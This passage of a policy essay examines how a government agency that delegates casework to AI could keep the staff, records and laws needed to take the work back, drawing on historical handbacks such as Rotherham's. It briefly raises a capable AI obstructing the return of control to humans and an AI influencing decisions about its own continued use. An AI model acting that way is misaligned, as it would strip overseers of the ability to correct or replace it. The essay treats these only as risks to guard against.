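Two months earlier, the evaluation group METR had reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Neither organisation tested whether a model would obstruct the return of control to humans, so the review is not evidence that one would. But an AI system that could run a ministry for twenty years would be far more capable than the models METR considered, so METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low would not apply to it.

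### Jedlička's objection that people would resist

All of this assumes that delegation would go far enough to cause these problems. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that it would. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, among others, describe a society that slides into disempowerment with hardly any opposition. In their account every feedback loop makes matters worse, but real societies argue about new technology, organise against it and sometimes fight over it.

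His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who won rules on AI after striking in 2023. He adds that the workers whom AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were. People might also act before AI becomes powerful enough to govern, because they expect it to, so a forecast of disempowerment could help to prevent it. Jedlička calls such a break in social life, caused by the anticipation of very advanced AI, a "social singularity".

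He also expects countries to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ. This may be his most important point for recovery, because if even a few countries kept people in charge of their courts and tax offices, those people could later teach officials in countries that had not.

Kulveit and colleagues address resistance by arguing that a state run by AI would no longer need the people who strike or mutiny. Jedlička thinks they deal with conflict too briefly, but he does not show that protest would still work once the state could manage without the protesters. The Luddites are a weak example for him because the machines stayed. He accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any sudden unrest.

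Some of the mechanisms he describes could also make it harder to hand governance back to humans. He expects AI to create a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on it, and some people to grow attached to AI companions. Claimants used to getting an answer in an afternoon might oppose the handover too.

In the historical cases, resistance to outside rule was common and often worked. Timorese leaders pushed the UN to share power sooner, and the riots in Kosovo helped bring about talks on its status. But resistance can make a government want its work back without making it able to do that work. Protest did not produce judges in East Timor, and the Congolese soldiers' mutiny drove out officials whom nobody could replace.

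Whether Jedlička is right to be hopeful therefore depends heavily on when people resist. If protests forced the imaginary agency to resume handling its own claims after three years, about 1,850 of its 2,000 caseworkers would still be under retirement age. After twenty years, it would have 500 people working at half the old pace.

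## Safeguards that would keep a handback possible

With good safeguards, the imaginary benefits agency would be almost as able to take its work back after twenty years of delegation as after three. No agency is known to have tried a full set of these safeguards, so much of the evidence comes from places that had none of them.

### Casework and junior posts reserved for people

To prevent both deskilling and never-skilling, an agency could have people decide a fixed share of cases without AI, and keep junior posts in which newcomers learn by working on those cases.

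The reserved cases should be a random sample. Managers who picked them by hand would probably pick easy ones, which wouldn't prepare caseworkers for harder ones. Once a caseworker had recorded a decision, the AI system could decide the same case, and a second caseworker could settle any disagreement. Claimants in the sample would wait longer, but they would have some protection against an out-of-practice caseworker. The agency would also learn how often its staff make mistakes and how often its software does.

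Some employers already use milder versions. Singh and colleagues mention workplaces where people must handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI, or commit to a judgement before consulting it. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind suggest that AI systems should occasionally give people tasks the AI would otherwise do, purely to maintain their skills. Because they think newcomers need to do more than watch an AI work, they also propose giving junior staff tasks slightly beyond their current ability and reducing the AI's help as the staff improve.

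These ideas are sensible, but nobody has shown that they preserve skill over many years. The historical examples of the Congo's medical assistants and the Indiana counties that kept the old way of working are encouraging, but neither was planned as a safeguard.

Reserved casework requires money for salaries and staff time, and staff could reduce it to a formality by asking a chatbot for the answers, as some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study did despite warnings. Comparing caseworkers' decisions with the software's might catch some of this, since a caseworker who keeps making the same mistakes as the software is probably copying it.

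### Staff who can specify and audit the work

An agency can avoid the Afghan ministries' dependence on contractors by keeping a core staff who know the law, the casework and the software. These employees would write down what the AI system must do and check whether it does, and they could also brief a new supplier or train new caseworkers.

A reviewer who approves everything may have found no errors or may have stopped looking. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that use AI, recommends planting known errors in the work to see how many the reviewers catch. If a team has no track record with a task and does not review every output, the framework recommends checking 20 percent at first and lowering the rate as evidence builds up. The framework is untested, and Bara describes its thresholds as estimates.

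The main evidence for keeping a core comes from cases without one, such as when Britain's defence ministry moved responsibilities for the Astute submarines to private companies.

A core might need only a few dozen people, but suppliers would compete to hire them and could often pay more. The core could also turn into an office that only manages contracts. To prevent that, its members should regularly go back to deciding reserved cases themselves.

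### Records and software that work without the supplier

To avoid Denmark's trouble with unreliable records, an agency would need its own readable copy of every case file, with the evidence, the rule applied and the reason given. It would also need basic software that could record decisions and pay people without the AI.

Bara recommends keeping a register of everything the team has delegated, with the reason, how much humans check the work, and how well the AI has performed so far. A government agency should also list the legal deadlines that would keep running if the system stopped, as they did in Denmark.

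Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that American law requires agencies to give their true reasons for a decision, not plausible ones invented afterwards. It is hard to know whether an AI system's stated reasons meet that standard, so each case file should hold enough evidence for a person to decide the case afresh. An agency could test this by giving caseworkers old files with the outcomes removed and asking them to decide the cases.

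Storing records is cheap, but maintaining a second set of software is expensive, and a supplier may charge more for a contract that is easy to leave. The safeguard is worth little if the agency pays for a copy of its data every year but never tries to use it.

### Rehearsals without the AI

An agency could measure its fallback capacity directly by switching the AI off for a fixed period, having its staff run the service, and counting the cases they decide and the errors they make. This could keep the agency from discovering its dependence too late, as happened to Afghanistan's president.

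Results achieved with AI can't replace this test, as the logic-puzzle experiment showed. A rehearsal also tests the records, software and managers, which no individual exam can. But a few days a year is very little practice, so rehearsals are better at revealing lost skill than at preventing the loss.

Some claimants wait longer because of the test. Managers could make the result look better by choosing a quiet week, borrowing the best staff from other offices and setting hard cases aside. Someone outside the agency should choose the date, and the agency should publish the result even when it is embarrassing.

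### A benefits office with 10,000 cases a month

Suppose an office receives 10,000 cases a month and, as at the imaginary agency, each experienced caseworker can decide 200 a year. Deciding every case by hand would take 600 caseworkers. The office finds that 30 percent of its cases are urgent, mostly from people with no other income, and decides that its staff must always be able to handle those cases by hand.

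| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback target | 3,000 cases a month | 30% of all cases |
| Experienced caseworkers | 180 | 200 cases a year each when working full time |
| Trainees | 27 | 9 recruits a year to replace the 5% who leave, with 3 years of training |
| Practice quota | 975 cases a month, about 10% | 50 a year for each caseworker and 100 for each trainee |
| Audit | About 1,800 AI decisions a month | 20% of the cases that the AI decides |
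| Rehearsal | One week every quarter | About 690 urgent cases to decide each time |

The 180 caseworkers spend a quarter of their time on reserved cases. They spend the rest on audits, appeals, teaching and helping claimants. If checking a decision takes a third as long as making one, the audits alone take the equivalent of 36 people's time.

The cost of the reserve depends on how much of that other work the office would have paid for anyway. If it would have paid for all of the work, the reserve adds only the practice time, equal to 45 full-time caseworkers, and the 27 trainees, for a total of 72 people, or 12 percent of the old workforce. If it would have paid for none of the work, the reserve costs all 207 salaries, about 35 percent of the old workforce.

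During a rehearsal week, the caseworkers spend all their time deciding urgent cases. The other 1,600 or so cases wait until the following week, when the AI clears them. Each year, the four rehearsals take about ten staff-years from audits, appeals and other work. A week may be too short to reveal exhaustion or a growing backlog, so the office might also run one district without AI for a month every few years.

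Fifty cases a year may not be enough practice. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, with the decay strength used earlier, someone who works unaided a quarter of the time would have a skill of only 0.14 out of 1. The model is untested, and hearing appeals also exercises judgement, so the true figure could be much higher. The office should treat the quota as a first guess and raise it if staff do badly in rehearsals.

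With this reserve, the office could take back only some of the work at first. At the training rate in the earlier illustration, going from 180 caseworkers to 600 would take about five to seven years, and the AI would have to decide some of the cases until then.

### Decisions that people may not delegate

Practical safeguards last longer if the law requires them. Caputo's paper on using AI to govern AI draws on rules that American courts developed for cases where Congress gives power to agencies that know more than it does. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit when it hands over a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might similarly keep some matters, such as the rules for autonomous AI in the military, in their own hands or under close supervision.

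For a benefits agency, a parliament could reserve for humans the rules on who qualifies, final appeals, the size of the practice quota and the choice to continue using AI. If officials relied on the AI's advice about whether to keep it, the system would be influencing a decision about its own use. Reserving these decisions makes them slower, and it achieves little if an official just signs what the software has drafted, which many existing laws leave room for.

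### What existing oversight rules leave out

Most current rules try to keep a person involved in each important decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only if people meaningfully review high-impact decisions.

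Green found little evidence that such oversight works. Most research suggested that people couldn't reliably do what the policies required, partly because they relied too much on the algorithm's advice. He argues that these policies can do harm by making a bad system look safe and letting agencies and suppliers blame the low-level official who approved its output.

His survey predates today's AI systems, but these may be even harder to oversee because their output is more fluent and their mistakes are less obvious. The criticism applies directly to the audit core, which therefore needs planted errors. It applies much less to reserved casework, where people decide for themselves instead of checking a machine.

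The EU's AI Act is more detailed. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in 2026, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for problems, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some biometric identification systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

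Article 14 requires that pressing the stop button halt the system "in a safe state", but it does not require an organisation to keep people who could then do the work. That suits a machine on a factory floor. If a benefits system halts, however, claimants stop getting decisions, which is safe only if someone else can make them.

Even the existing duties may be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the law focuses on AI providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. In a government office, that context might include a manager who expects a caseworker to approve 200 decisions a day.

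The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the EU has postponed these rules. They will apply from December 2027 to listed uses, including decisions on public benefits, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October, standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards that would help companies comply. Governments therefore still have time to add a duty to maintain fallback capacity, though they may not want another requirement.

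Japan's rule that officials must maintain their expertise comes closer, and a rehearsal would show whether they had done so.

Green would instead require agencies to justify a system before using it. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the task and give evidence that any human oversight works. It could not start using the system until the public had reviewed and approved the explanation. A plan for returning the work to people would fit in the same document.

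### Expiry dates and an independent judge

A parliament could let an agency delegate to AI for four years at a time, with permission expiring unless parliament voted to renew it. This would avoid an open-ended mandate like that of Bosnia's High Representative.

The threat of expiry must be believable, though. If staff can't run the service, a parliament must choose between renewal and collapse, and it will renew every time. A milder penalty would work better. An agency that failed its rehearsals could keep its existing system, but it would have to enlarge its human reserve and could not delegate anything new. Bara proposes a similar imbalance for small teams, which need at least five good cycles before they stop reviewing every output but must return to full review immediately after a critical error. Suppliers will also charge more for a contract that might expire early.

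Parliament would need an outsider, as Kai Eide was in Kosovo, to assess whether the agency was ready for a handback, because the agency wants to keep its savings and the supplier wants to keep its contract. A national audit office might do this if it employed people who had recently decided cases and did not rely on the same AI system for its conclusions. It should set the tests in advance and watch staff take them, because an agency's records can look good even after its staff have lost the skills.

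### How Rotherham got its powers back

England has used a procedure of this kind. In February 2015 the government took most decisions away from elected councillors in Rotherham, a town in the north, after reports exposed child sexual exploitation there and a government inspection concluded that the council was not fit for purpose. Five commissioners took over all the council cabinet's decisions, as well as licensing, for up to four years.

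According to the Rotherham MBC Commissioner Team's *Lessons Learnt*, written in 2018, the commissioners told the council early on how it could recover its powers. They would first take every decision, then return some powers, then most of them, and finally arrange an outside "health check" before leaving. They would recommend returning a function only if it met four tests:

- The service was good enough and gave no serious cause for concern about value for money.
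- Its managers were good enough and had plans to improve it further.
- A peer review or another check under the commissioners' direction had confirmed its quality.
- The commissioners thought individual councillors were ready to take charge of it.

Councillors kept practising in the meantime. Cabinet members helped develop policy, and licensing board members sat beside the commissioner who decided each case. At first, officials tended to pass every decision upwards, so the commissioners kept the council's existing rules on what officials could decide for themselves.

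Powell (2018), in *Rotherham Metropolitan Borough Council*, a letter from the ministry in charge, sets out the dates and the evidence behind each step.

| Date | What the council took back | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | About 30% of functions, including benefits, housing and schools | Commissioners' reports |
| December 2016 | Licensing | The four tests, plus letters of assurance from two law firms |
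| March 2017 | Adult social care, audit, economic growth and other functions | Commissioners' reports |
| September 2017 | Waste collection, human resources, community safety and two others | Commissioners' reports |
| September 2018 | Children's services and all remaining powers | A school and care inspectorate's report, and the health check |

The commissioners could recommend returning functions, but ministers decided whether to do so. In November 2016 the lead commissioner recommended returning nine functions, and the government at first proposed returning only six.

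Returned powers came with supervision. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2016), councillors had to send a commissioner any report they planned to base a decision on. The commissioner could give formal advice, and a councillor who rejected it had to explain why in writing. Both groups sat in the same public meetings, where councillors decided some items and commissioners decided others. For a later stage, the government's *Proposed return of further powers to Rotherham* included a commissioner's right to veto cabinet decisions.

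Children's services, where the failures had been worst, were handed back last. They had seven tests of their own, including one to bring the number of permanent social workers close to the national average. Another council, Lincolnshire, gave detailed advice.

The commissioners worked 448 days in the first year, in addition to a full-time managing director, and 114 days in the third. They left in September 2018. The Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Rotherham intervention* (2019) records that the council submitted an independent review in February 2019 and that the intervention ended on 31 March 2019, its original expiry date.

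This is good evidence that a staged return can work. But the main account comes from the commissioners, who had reason to present the return as a success and who also set the topics for the health check. The task was also easier than a handback from AI would be, because council employees had gone on running the services and Rotherham could recruit experienced managers from elsewhere in England.

Requiring officials to write an explanation every time they reject an AI system's advice, but not when they accept it, could backfire, because most would soon accept the advice. An agency could avoid this by showing officials the advice only after they had recorded a decision.

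### Whether competition would strip out the reserve

Keeping people ready to take over from AI looks wasteful as long as the AI works. Bara admits that checks on reviewers, including periodic work without AI, "may be the first practices sacrificed under pressure". Tomašev and colleagues expect competing AI agents to skip expensive safety checks for the same reason, and they want a minimum level of checking to be mandatory for some kinds of task.

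A legal minimum would work fairly well for a benefits office. The main danger there is that a finance ministry looking for savings would cut the reserve, and a quota set in law is harder to cut than a budget line. The reserve in the example would cost between 12 and 35 percent of the old wage bill, so the office could still save a lot.

The objection is much stronger for an army or a tax office that faces opponents using AI. A country could keep people there too, but it might have to employ them in addition to a fully automated service instead of giving them a share of the live work. They would then practise on old cases or in exercises, which would cost more and probably help less. Agreements between countries could ease the pressure, though armies would find it hard to verify how many people their rivals had kept.

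Although no law can stop a parliament from abolishing the reserve, a law can make that choice public, and the latest rehearsal results would show voters what they would lose.

### Whether a weakened agency could run the safeguards

Auditors, teachers and independent judges all need the expertise that delegation erodes. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, writes that "each successful delegation can remove another occasion for learning how to govern delegation". Yao applies this argument even to an AI that does every task perfectly, so better technology would not solve the problem. Yao adds that a right to refuse AI means little if an institution can't rebuild the practice it gave up.

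An agency that goes twenty years without reserving cases for human caseworkers might have nobody who could write a fair test, and it might end up asking the AI to write one. An agency that starts early can maintain the expertise its safeguards need, because caseworkers who decide reserved cases can become auditors, and auditors can train the next recruits.

That cycle could still weaken as each generation learns a little less than the one before. Fixed reference points would make the decline easier to see. The agency could record how quickly and accurately its staff worked before it adopted the AI. It could also keep a set of old cases with agreed answers and the rules that applied at the time. Finally, it could leave some districts under human control, as Indiana did by accident, and compare them with the rest.

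Yao also warns against leaving all the understanding to a few experts. Claimants, their lawyers and journalists need to know enough to challenge a decision, and their complaints might reveal a problem that the agency's auditors missed.

### What to set up before delegating

An agency needs to take some of these measures before it delegates the work to AI. It can measure the speed and error rate of its staff only while they still do the work. It should also secure its rights to data and software before signing a contract, because a supplier that already runs the service has little reason to offer them cheaply.

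Parliament should pass the practice quota, the expiry date and the list of reserved decisions at the same time as the permission to delegate. If it waits, the agency will already have spent the savings and will resist giving them back. The independent judge should also exist by the time Parliament grants the permission, so that it can watch experienced caseworkers and learn how a competent office works.

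Recruitment should continue without a break, since a five-year pause would leave a gap that moves through the workforce for the next forty years. The exact size of the quota and a detailed timetable for a full handback can wait until the first rehearsals.

An agency that has already delegated its work should begin by finding everyone who has decided cases without AI, including retirees. While these people still remember how to do the job, the agency could pair them with new recruits on a small number of live cases.
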